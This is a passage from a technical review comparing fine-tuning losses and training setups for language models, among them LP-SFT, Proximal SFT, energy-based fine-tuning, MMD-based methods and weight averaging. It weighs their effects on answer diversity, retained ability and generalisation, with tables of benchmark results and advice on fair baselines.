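| Cross-entropy | 45.2 / 81.0 | 64.9 / 86.8 |
| DFT | 40.3 / 59.8 | 68.1 / 74.2 |
| GEM | 43.0 / 83.6 | 61.4 / 89.6 |
| Anchored SFT | 46.1 / 77.6 | 77.7 / 87.2 |
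| LP-SFT | 54.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 92.3 |

No method improved on the base model, so these scores measure how much ability each method preserved. LP-SFT had the best pass@k on both tests. Anchored SFT matched the base model's programming accuracy on single attempts but fell six points below it at pass@10. All the runs used one random seed.

Much of LP-SFT's benefit comes simply from anchoring the model to its pretrained distribution. On Qwen3-4B, the average of nine scores was 53.3 with cross-entropy and 58.8 with LP-SFT. Versions without one or both of LP-SFT's two design choices still averaged between 56.8 and 57.5. Applying the penalty to the whole vocabulary instead of ten tokens raised the average only slightly, to 59.0.

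The short list lets LP-SFT use less compute than Anchored SFT for large models. Its software runs the base model over the data once, stores the ten largest logits at each position, and reuses them in every epoch. For Qwen2.5-72B, LP-SFT took 145 GPU-hours, 25 for this step and 120 for training. Cross-entropy took 120 and Anchored SFT took 238. On MATH-500, at that model size, LP-SFT scored 55.9% on pass@1 and 88.4% on pass@16, while Anchored SFT scored 55.6% and 81.4%.

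### Limiting the size of each change

A loss can also limit how quickly the model moves without fixing where it ends up. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapt this idea from the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Their method, Proximal SFT, compares the model's probability for the demonstrated token with that of a recent copy of the model. With r as the ratio of the new probability to the old, training maximises

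min(r, 1 + ε)

At the start of each round, r is 1 and the gradient is the same as cross-entropy's. Once r exceeds 1 + ε, the token has no gradient until the software refreshes the copy. With ε = 0.28, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.0128 in one round, and needs about 16 rounds at that pace to reach 0.5. A token with probability above 0.78 never reaches the limit, because its probability can't grow by 28%. The limit therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens without stopping it. In long mathematical solutions, the tokens that reached the limit were often words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

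Over about ten epochs of training on such solutions, entropy dropped sharply after each epoch with cross-entropy but changed smoothly with Proximal SFT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six mathematics tests rose from 38.0 to 48.0 with cross-entropy and to 47.0 with Proximal SFT. Its average on seven other tests fell from 59.9 to 57.9 with cross-entropy but rose to 61.3 with Proximal SFT. Most of that difference came from IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. These results are averages over attempts, so they don't show whether the smoother entropy also improved pass@k.

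### Learning new material and correcting errors

An anchor can preserve the base model's mistakes along with its good alternatives. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, while every training example shows the right one. A fixed target with g = 0.7 and the base model as r gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, however much data there is. With Anchored SFT's much weaker penalty, about 0.03 would remain. LP-SFT and PriFT-prob impose no such lower limit, because their losses are lowest when the right answer has probability 1.

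The clearest evidence that anchoring slows learning comes from Proximal SFT. Zhu, Xie and colleagues varied how often they updated the comparison copy of the model, and in one run they used the original model throughout.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 8.8 | 73.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.1 | 23.0 | 54.4 |
| Proximal, copy refreshed every 4 steps | 22.5 | 22.9 | 72.1 |
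| Proximal, copy refreshed every 8 steps | 19.4 | 22.0 | 73.0 |
| Proximal, copy never refreshed | 13.0 | 11.2 | 76.5 |

When the original model was kept as the anchor throughout training, the model improved at math only about a sixth as much as it did with cross-entropy. Refreshing the anchor every four steps closed this gap and still preserved most of the instruction-following ability. Proximal SFT can take longer, though. In the main comparison, this model's best checkpoint came after 1,300 steps, compared with 700 for cross-entropy.

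In the medical experiment by Zhu and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to ordinary cross-entropy removed nearly all the gain from training. LP-SFT also improved the model less than cross-entropy did when the base model was weak in the subject. Training on mathematics raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 8.6% to 31.7% with cross-entropy, but only to 25.4% with LP-SFT. Pass@16 was also lower with LP-SFT, at 66.2% against 70.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger base models offer more reliable alternatives to preserve. In the same Llama experiment, LP-SFT did retain more of the model's programming ability than cross-entropy.

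An anchor doesn't always prevent a model from improving in a subject where it starts out weak. Anchored SFT succeeded in medicine, and *PriFT* found the same pattern in its own test. After one epoch on 100,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 42.4% with Anchored SFT, 42.0% with PriFT-mass and 33.5% with cross-entropy. But these are multiple-choice tests, and a model can also improve on them by making better use of what it already knows. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on the base model's knowledge, and that they haven't systematically studied which abilities it might sacrifice.

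Xie and colleagues try to reduce this dependence with Target-SFT, which adds a teacher model with better predictions. Like DFT, it sets g to the demonstrated token's current probability. It gives the remaining share to a blend of the model's own distribution and the teacher's. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. When the model gives the demonstrated token a low probability, the teacher can raise the share of alternatives that the model underestimates.

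After medical training, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 47.4% with cross-entropy, 38.6% with DFT's weighting and 47.7% with Target-SFT. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 16.7%, 32.9% and 38.1% with the same three methods. Matching the teacher more directly, with a fixed weight, gave 41.9% in medicine and 30.8% in mathematics, so access to the teacher doesn't explain the whole gain. But the method needs a teacher that has already had the kind of training the developer wants to provide. The reported scores are also averages over 16 attempts, so they don't show whether the teacher makes the answers more varied or only more accurate.

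## Matching whole generated texts instead of single tokens

Losses that keep a model near its pretrained distribution change the target for each token, but the model still learns to predict each token from preceding text that a person or another model wrote. In use, the model continues its own text. If it writes an odd sentence early on, every later token depends on that sentence, and the training examples may not cover what should follow it. Researchers call training on supplied text "teacher forcing" and the resulting mismatch "exposure bias". This objection to cross-entropy is separate from the other two because it applies however the loss weights its tokens.

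### How small errors accumulate

In the earlier example of a 500-token solution, a 0.1% chance of a bad token at each step spoils 39% of answers but adds only about 0.001 to the average loss per token. The loss also doesn't measure how well the model recovers from a bad token, because the training texts don't contain the model's own mistakes.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Braverman and colleagues that measured the entropy of successive generated tokens. This entropy would stay level if a model imitated its data perfectly, but it rose as the text got longer. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a blog post about the same work, acknowledges that the problem would disappear at the optimum of cross-entropy, which no real model reaches.

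Studies of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", have measured the mismatch more directly. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) summed the KL divergence between teacher and student over the tokens of long answers. The total grew faster when the student continued its own text than when it continued the training text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies a target for each token. But *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found that the teacher's predictions also drift as the student's text gets longer, so the targets may become less reliable.

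Training on a model's own imperfect output doesn't always help. *S²LMR* (2026) trained a system that searches long documents in several steps. At the original document length, training on predicted earlier steps gave about the same accuracy as training on correct ones, but accuracy fell faster with predicted steps as the documents got longer.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi and colleagues published in March 2026, compares short continuations written by the model with the real one. A training step for code works as follows:

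1. The software cuts a training text at some point. The text before the cut is the context, c, and the next eight tokens are the real continuation, y.
2. The model writes four continuations of the same length.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads each continuation after its context. Its internal activations at three depths form a feature vector, φ.
4. The software gives each of the four a reward based on its features. A reinforcement learning update then raises the probability of those that did better than the others.

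To save time, the software cuts each text at many points and generates all the continuations in parallel.

The goal is for the model's continuations to have the same average features as real ones:

L_FM = average over c of ‖E_model[φ] − E_data[φ]‖²

E_model and E_data are averages over the model's continuations and the real ones. The second can't be computed directly, because a dataset usually has only one real continuation of each context. EBFT therefore uses that continuation's features in its place:

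L_CFM = average over c and y of ‖E_model[φ] − φ(y)‖²

Suppose a single feature equals 1 for "coffee" and −1 for "tea", and people choose each half the time. If the model's average feature is m, the first loss is m². The second is (m − 1)² for half the examples and (m + 1)² for the other half, which averages to m² + 1. The extra 1 is the variance of the feature in the real continuations, which training can't change, so both losses have the same gradient and are lowest at m = 0.

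Like cross-entropy, this loss can teach variety only if the data contain different continuations of the same or similar contexts.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. If "cocoa" had a feature value of 0, a model that always answered "cocoa" would have the right average. Jelassi and colleagues use thousands of features to make this kind of coincidence unlikely. If the features are rich enough to rule out such coincidences, the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule.

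The reward for continuation j, out of n samples, is

r_j = 2 φ_j·φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} φ_j·φ_i

The first term rewards similarity to the real continuation, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other samples. Suppose "coffee" and "tea" have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, and the model writes "coffee" three times and "tea" once. If the real answer is "coffee", each "coffee" gets a reward of 0.67 and "tea" gets 0. If the real answer is "tea", each "coffee" gets −1.33 and "tea" gets 2. When the data contain both answers equally often, "tea" has the higher average reward, so training moves the model towards writing both equally often.

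The main experiments first whiten the features, rescaling them so that a few strong ones don't dominate. This weakens the second term. A lemma in the paper shows that with only four samples and thousands of features, whitening makes the feature vectors of any two different continuations perpendicular. That term then penalizes only exact repeats, and a paraphrase counts as completely different.

Jelassi and colleagues add cross-entropy to this loss:

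L = L_FM + γ L_CE

They tried γ values of 0, 0.03 and 0.1. Higher values reduced cross-entropy on unseen examples faster but made little difference to accuracy on programming tests.

### Results and sampling cost

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions and, separately, on 40,000 files of raw Python code. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. They compared EBFT with cross-entropy and with reinforcement learning, which used unit tests as the reward for code and BLEU for translation. They couldn't use reinforcement learning on the raw code because it has no tests.

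The table shows average pass@k for code. For translation, it shows the best COMET score among k samples, multiplied by 100. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality. All sampling used temperature 0.6.

| Training data | k | Before training | Cross-entropy | EBFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | 1 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| | 4 | 60.6 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
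| | 16 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Raw Python | 1 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 52.4 | – |
| | 4 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | – |
| | 16 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 76.9 | – |
| Translation | 1 | 61.1 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| | 4 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| | 16 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 76.1 |

EBFT also scored higher than cross-entropy with greedy decoding, by 6.5 points on the programming questions and 4.4 on raw Python, so its advantage doesn't come only from sharper sampling.

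On unseen programming solutions, EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy (0.207) than training on cross-entropy did (0.289). The cross-entropy model therefore hadn't reached the lowest possible value of its own loss, and part of EBFT's lead may come from better fitting in general. The raw Python result is better evidence for training on the model's own continuations, because the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy there but EBFT's pass@1 was 5.7 points higher.

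The gain may not come from matching meaning. Results got only slightly worse when Jelassi and colleagues gave the feature network random weights, and they didn't improve with a larger feature network. EBFT also removes only a little of the mismatch between training and generation, since during training the model never sees more than seven of its own tokens before predicting the next. Even so, on much longer continuations, the features of its text stayed closer to those of real text than the cross-entropy model's did.

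Sampling makes EBFT slow. One pass through the programming questions took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for cross-entropy on one GPU. Jelassi and colleagues say their software is not well optimised, and they suggest using EBFT after ordinary SFT. According to Microsoft Research's *New fine-tuning of language models*, Microsoft already uses the method internally.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

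EBFT compares continuations of one context at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare two whole collections of texts, such as a model's outputs and the texts people wrote. It needs a kernel, k, which scores the similarity of two texts. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for texts with identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If x and x′ are human texts and y and y′ are generated ones, then

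MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two terms measure similarity within each collection, and the third measures similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are the same. If the kernel is instead the product φ(x)·φ(y), MMD² is the squared distance between average features, which EBFT minimises.

For single words, let the kernel be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If people answer "coffee" and "tea" equally often and the model answers "coffee" 90% of the time, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It rises to 0.5 for a model that always answers "coffee", and also for one that answers "coffee" half the time and the same nonsense word the other half. A high MMD can therefore mean too little variety or the wrong kind, and a fall in MMD doesn't show which has improved.

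Readers don't always prefer a closer match to human texts. *Open CDLM* (2026), which uses MMD to evaluate language models, notes that MMD can conflict with human preference when a model avoids bad writing that the human texts contain.

### Distribution Fine Tuning

*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, May 2026), a blog post reporting one author's experiment, used MMD to test whether SFT reproduces the style of its training texts. Distribution Fine Tuning is meant to make the whole set of outputs resemble the training set. It is unrelated to Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method by Wu and colleagues that has the same initials but weights single tokens by their probability.

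Rosmine fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web texts, using other models to write a matching prompt for each. The models then wrote texts for 2,000 new prompts. With cross-entropy, a clear gap in MMD remained at every temperature tested. For each model size, the table compares the best cross-entropy result over many training and sampling settings with the result from a single setting of Distribution Fine Tuning. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 mini preferred the model's text to the human one.

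| Model size | MMD: cross-entropy | MMD: Distribution Fine Tuning | Win rate: cross-entropy | Win rate: Distribution Fine Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.047 | 0.025 | 13.5% | 20% |
| 8 billion | 0.041 | 0.023 | 18.5% | 28% |
| 14 billion | 0.037 | 0.018 | 24.5% | 40% |

Distribution Fine Tuning roughly halved the MMD. Training with cross-entropy on more data of the same kind might not have done so, since cross-entropy models trained on half the texts had about the same MMD as those trained on all.

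Two simpler measures show how the 14-billion-parameter model's texts changed: the share with at least three consecutive sentences that start with the same word, and the share that contain non-English characters.

| Source of texts | Repeated sentence openings | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
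| Cross-entropy, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

With cross-entropy, raising the temperature made repetition less common but stray characters more common. Text generated after Distribution Fine Tuning was about as repetitive as human writing and had slightly fewer stray characters than cross-entropy text at temperature 0.9, but its stray-character rate of 8.1% was still far above the human rate.

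Nobody else can check how the method works, because Rosmine keeps the algorithm secret and plans to sell training with it. In the post, Rosmine says that the method optimises the distribution of outputs, but not whether MMD is the training loss. The results therefore show that another method could reduce the gap SFT left, but not that teacher forcing caused the gap.

### Variety across prompts and within one prompt

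Most of Rosmine's measures compare texts written for different prompts. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Self-BLEU across prompts was 0.079 with cross-entropy at temperature 0.9, 0.063 with Distribution Fine Tuning and 0.061 for human texts. The model therefore used fewer stock phrases after Distribution Fine Tuning, but its answers to the same prompt might still be similar to each other.

EBFT also seems to improve accuracy more than variety. On raw Python, its lead over cross-entropy fell from 5.7 points with one sample to 2.2 with 16, and in translation it fell from 1.7 to zero. The lead should grow with the number of samples if EBFT's main benefit is more varied answers. EBFT does seem to preserve more variety than reinforcement learning, whose best-of-16 BLEU scores in translation fell late in training.

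Story writing provides better evidence that training a model on its own texts can bring their overall mix closer to human writing. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 human stories and compared 200 of its stories with human ones on 15 features, such as tone and pacing. SFT moved the mix of features further from the human mix. The stories also lost coherence and got stuck in loops, which Damani and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. They continued training with a reward from a second network trained to distinguish human stories from generated ones. This kept the mix close to the human one but barely improved the stories' win rate. Like Rosmine's measurements, these describe a whole collection of texts, not repeated answers to one prompt.

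A term that penalises similarity between samples can still be important for diversity. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used MMD directly as the training loss for models that refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Some of these models quickly collapsed when the loss rewarded only similarity to real texts.

Developers who know what mix of answers they want can also train for it directly. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to match the share of outputs in each category to a chosen target. This doesn't require human examples with the right mix, but the developer must decide in advance which differences between answers matter.

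## Keeping cross-entropy and changing the data, training length or weights

Another response to the criticisms of cross-entropy is that the loss is fine but developers use it badly. They may train for too long or too briefly, on prompts that never vary, with only one answer to each. If so, they can change the training length or the data and keep the loss. Weight decay and noisy embeddings, which are ordinary remedies for overfitting, did little for diversity in the GEM experiments, but other changes have done better.

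### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B with ordinary cross-entropy for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. At several points in training, they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and measured diversity by counting distinct final answers, counting distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and comparing the meaning of the solutions with embeddings. Diversity fell on all three measures as training continued. The model came to favour a single line of reasoning for each problem, as well as a single answer.

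Pass@1 kept rising throughout, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. A developer would therefore want a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for single answers and an early one for repeated sampling. Dang and colleagues combine the two by averaging every weight:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late

The combined model averages each weight across an early checkpoint, taken at the end of the first epoch, and a late one. For example, a weight of 0.20 in the early checkpoint and 0.30 in the late one becomes 0.25. The combined model is the same size as either checkpoint, so it takes no more compute to run. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 as WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the pretrained model it started from.

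Weight averaging recovered almost all of the lost pass@k on GSM8K and also improved pass@1, and with averaging both scores rose steadily as training continued. On MATH-500, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several samples.

The narrowing was milder in a larger model trained on long reasoning. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, pass@16 and pass@32 never fell, but their growth slowed while pass@1 kept improving at the same rate. Averaging the final checkpoint with the third-epoch checkpoint still raised both pass@1 and pass@k.

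### Why a higher temperature does not do the same

Dang and colleagues explain the difference through the model's error rate on each problem, which is 1 minus its chance of success on one attempt. The chance that two attempts both fail is the error rate squared. Averaged over problems, this gives

pass@2 = 1 − [(mean error rate)² + variance of the error rate]

Of the two models described at the start, one solves each of two problems half the time, and the other always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a mean error rate of 0.5. The first model's error rate has no variance across problems and its pass@2 is 0.75, while the second model's error rate has a variance of 0.25 and its pass@2 is 0.5. Long fine-tuning makes a model more like the second. The fine-tuned model's mean error rate falls, but it becomes nearly certain of one answer to each problem, so its error rates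 cluster near 0 and 1.

Raising the temperature reverses this trade-off. The model is more likely to sample something other than its confident wrong answers, but it also makes more errors on problems it solved reliably at lower temperatures. When Dang and colleagues sampled the last Gemma checkpoint at temperature 1.5, the variance fell and the mean error rate rose, whereas weight averaging reduced both. They tried temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, and no checkpoint trained with cross-entropy alone matched the pass@k of the final averaged model.

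For more than two attempts, the proof gives only an upper bound on pass@k, found by raising the bracketed term in the formula to the power k/2. This bound can be much higher than the true value. For the second model above, it is 0.996 at k = 16, while the true pass@k is still 0.5. The formula therefore explains the direction of the change better than its size.

It also does not explain why averaging should lower the mean error rate. Dang and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with a linear classifier whose weights keep growing after it has separated its training examples, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the early and late weights of such a classifier differed only in size, averaging them would shrink the logits exactly as a higher temperature does. The extra benefit of averaging must therefore come from another change late in training, such as a change in which answers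 the model ranks highest.

A search over sampling settings suggests that a well-chosen temperature recovers much of the loss at small k. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, with temperatures from 0.8 to 1.8, the best pass@8 was 76.0% across all checkpoints and 73.7% at the last one. (The main text attributes some of the same results to Gemma.) Using the last checkpoint's eight most probable distinct answers, instead of drawing eight samples that could repeat, would have raised its pass@8 to 87.8%. Many correct answers were therefore still in the model's distribution, but sampling missed them because it often produced the same few answers.

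### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

The other complaint about SFT is that it generalises badly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this to training prompts that never change. The experiments use Sokoban, a game in which the model pushes boxes onto targets, and General Points, in which it combines four playing cards into a formula that equals 24.

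With standard training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 98% of Sokoban games when the moves were "up", "down", "left" and "right", as in its training data. When the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model never succeeded. Lin and colleagues then tested a version that told the model to use numbers but accepted only the original words, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore the instruction naming the moves, which was identical in every training example.

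They then changed the data in two ways. First, they gave the moves random names in each Sokoban example and varied the values of the face cards in General Points. Each prompt explained the rule. Second, they added written reasoning. To get it, they trained Qwen3-8B on each game with reinforcement learning, sampled 16 solutions per prompt and kept the correct ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates. The figures for renamed moves and harder boards are each averages over three variants.

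| Training | Sokoban: as trained | Sokoban: renamed moves | Sokoban: harder boards | Cards: as trained | Cards: face cards worth 7 | Cards: larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| Varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 32% | 78% | 70% | 3% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 57% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 27% | 93% | 87% | 69% |

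With the cross-entropy loss function unchanged, varying the prompts trained the model to respond to the instructions, and adding reasoning improved its performance on harder problems. The results were much the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The reasoning examples came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same games. The Llama baseline reached only 43% on the Sokoban setting it was trained on, so it may have been undertrained. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves.

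They also tried penalties for moving away from the base model. On Llama, the strongest penalty on changes to the weights raised success with numbered moves from 0% to 62%, but lowered success with the original moves from 92% to 77%. Varying the prompts gave 91% success on both. They didn't test DFT or any other token weighting on the same data. Because they measured success and not variety, their results counter the claim that SFT can't generalise but don't address the claim that it makes answers alike.

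### Training length and the quality of the examples

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also kept cross-entropy and varied other parts of the training setup. Their main dataset paired 20,480 mathematics problems with long, automatically checked solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, had gained little in programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, its scores outside mathematics recovered and rose above the base model's. Testing only early in training would therefore have made the model appear to generalise poorly.

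The quality of the solutions also mattered. The table gives Qwen3-14B-Base's scores after eight epochs of training on each of three sets of solutions to the same problems. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
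| Qwen3-32B, final solution only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, with full reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

NuminaMath solutions are often short and sometimes skip steps. Training on them made the model worse on all four tests, while training on cleaner solutions to the same problems made it better. Even training on reasoning about a simple number game raised its MATH-500 score to 91.5%.

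This matters for DFT because its main experiments used NuminaMath data. Part of DFT's lead over cross-entropy there may come from protection against poor examples, which a developer could also get by replacing them. That can't be the whole explanation, since DFT also led when models were trained with each loss on the base model's own correct answers.

Overfitting was hard to induce in their setting. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Scores fell broadly only when they combined a doubled learning rate, no learning-rate decay and 16 epochs of training. However, Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained little from longer training or got worse. Training on long reasoning also made all three models in the safety test more likely to comply with harmful requests.

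Ren and colleagues report average accuracy, so their results don't show whether training for eight epochs made the answers more alike. Pass@k peaked early in the Gemma experiments, so a developer who follows Ren and colleagues' advice should measure pass@k separately. Saving a checkpoint after the first epoch would also let the developer use weight averaging later.

### Several answers to the same prompt

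The most direct way to keep a model's answers varied is to train it on several answers per prompt, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. If a prompt has three different answers that appear equally often, the loss is lowest when each gets a probability of 1/3. The average loss per answer is then ln 3, or about 1.10, whereas with a single answer it could fall to zero. A model can therefore memorise this training data completely and still give varied answers.

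Sha and colleagues showed this effect with board games by listing every optimal move. Karouzos and colleagues also credit broader data for the partial recovery of diversity in Olmo 3. Long solutions are a harder case, because a dataset can contain only a few of the many possible ones, and those few may be nearly identical.

OpenThoughts3 has 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, but in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that many were near-duplicates. A language model judged that all the solutions used essentially the same strategy for 58% of the 1,600 problems they had screened. They therefore built a measure of how much two solutions differ in method. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps. The software then matches each step of the shorter summary to the closest step in the longer one, and the score is the average embedding distance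 between the matched steps.

They used it to choose 100 problems with unusually varied solutions, and three very different solutions to each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on these 300 examples for 12 epochs and compared it with models trained on other sets of 300. The table covers the hardest problems in MATH-500. Diversity is 100 minus Self-BLEU among correct solutions, so a higher score means more varied solutions. "Harder" problems are those the model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, and "easier" problems are those it solved in 13 or more.

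| Training set | pass@1 | pass@16 | Diversity, harder | Diversity, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 problems, one solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% | 35.3 | 15.3 |
| 100 problems, three random solutions | 49.1% | 77.2% | 32.5 | 14.6 |
| 100 problems, three selected solutions | 52.6% | 79.3% | 38.2 | 14.3 |

Adding solutions at random made the wording slightly less varied and did not improve pass@16. Adding selected solutions increased diversity on the harder problems and slightly reduced it on the easier ones. The gain at pass@16 was between two and three problems out of 134, and it averaged 2.8 points over three benchmarks.

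Some of that gain came from the choice of problems. Pass@16 was 78.4% with selected problems and random solutions, and 77.4% with random problems and selected solutions, the same as with one solution per problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that multiple answers help by themselves, but it does show that extra answers are of little use if they all take the same approach.

Two smaller experiments measured only accuracy. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that training on ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as training on 50 problems with one solution each. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that two or five programs per coding problem gave a higher pass@1 than one, but the set of problems stayed the same, so the extra programs also increased the number of training examples.

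### What a fair test of a new loss requires

A new loss should have to beat a well-tuned cross-entropy baseline. At a minimum, the baseline's learning rate, number of epochs and sampling temperature should be tuned on problems that are not in the final test. The temperature should be tuned separately for each number of attempts per problem.

The learning rate alone can account for most of a method's apparent advantage over cross-entropy. In their Proximal SFT work, Zhu and colleagues also trained the cross-entropy baseline at a quarter of its original learning rate.

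| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Learning rate | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.00002 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 54.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.000005 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 68.9 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.000003 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 71.3 |

The lower rate lowered the score on each AIME by less than a point and reduced Proximal SFT's lead on instruction following from 17 points to about 2.5.

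Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, give a good example of how to make such comparisons. They compared SFT with a method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and twice as many settings for the other method. For each method, they picked the setting with the highest sum of new-task gain and retained ability. This tuning removed the other method's advantage on chemistry and tool use, where SFT was competitive, but not on legal questions. There, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while the other method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The study concerns forgetting, and all the main runs lasted two epochs, but the same procedure would work for diversity.

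Software bugs in the baseline can also skew a comparison. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined methods that blend SFT with reinforcement learning and had been reported to beat ordinary SFT. Some of the SFT baselines ran on a library with a bug that discarded all but the first part of each batch's gradient. A second bug averaged the loss incorrectly. Fixing both raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The new methods ran on other software, so the first bug affected only the SFT baselines. Training every loss with the same code avoids this imbalance. Wang and colleagues did this in the comparison where they found GEM worse than cross-entropy.

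### Which comparisons come close

Several studies tuned one of the three settings. Wu and colleagues tried four learning rates, and DFT performed best at all of them, but they sampled only at temperature 1.0. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) tested another token weighting, CIG-SFT, at five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002. CIG-SFT beat both cross-entropy and DFT at every rate, in both average accuracy and pass@16. A poorly chosen learning rate can't explain the result, because CIG-SFT won even at cross-entropy's best rate in that range.

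Other comparisons used the same settings for every loss, though those settings may suit one loss better than another. Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00002 throughout. *Beyond Log Likelihood* also trained for one epoch on its three main tasks, with a base learning rate of 0.00005 according to *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

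The best test of training length is the DCO experiment with written reasoning, where DCO still had a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy's best checkpoint. The best test of temperature is the experiment by Verine and colleagues, where cross-entropy outperformed their own loss. Dang and colleagues varied both temperature and training length for the baseline, but they were testing weight averaging rather than a new loss.

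Rosmine's test of Distribution Fine Tuning comes closest to the full standard, because it took the best cross-entropy result from many training and sampling settings, but Rosmine has not published the algorithm. None of the openly described losses has clearly beaten a cross-entropy baseline tuned in all three respects. The most important check missing for GEM and TOFU is a test of temperature, which researchers could run on the existing models without further training.

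## Whether a more diverse fine-tuned model gains more from reinforcement learning

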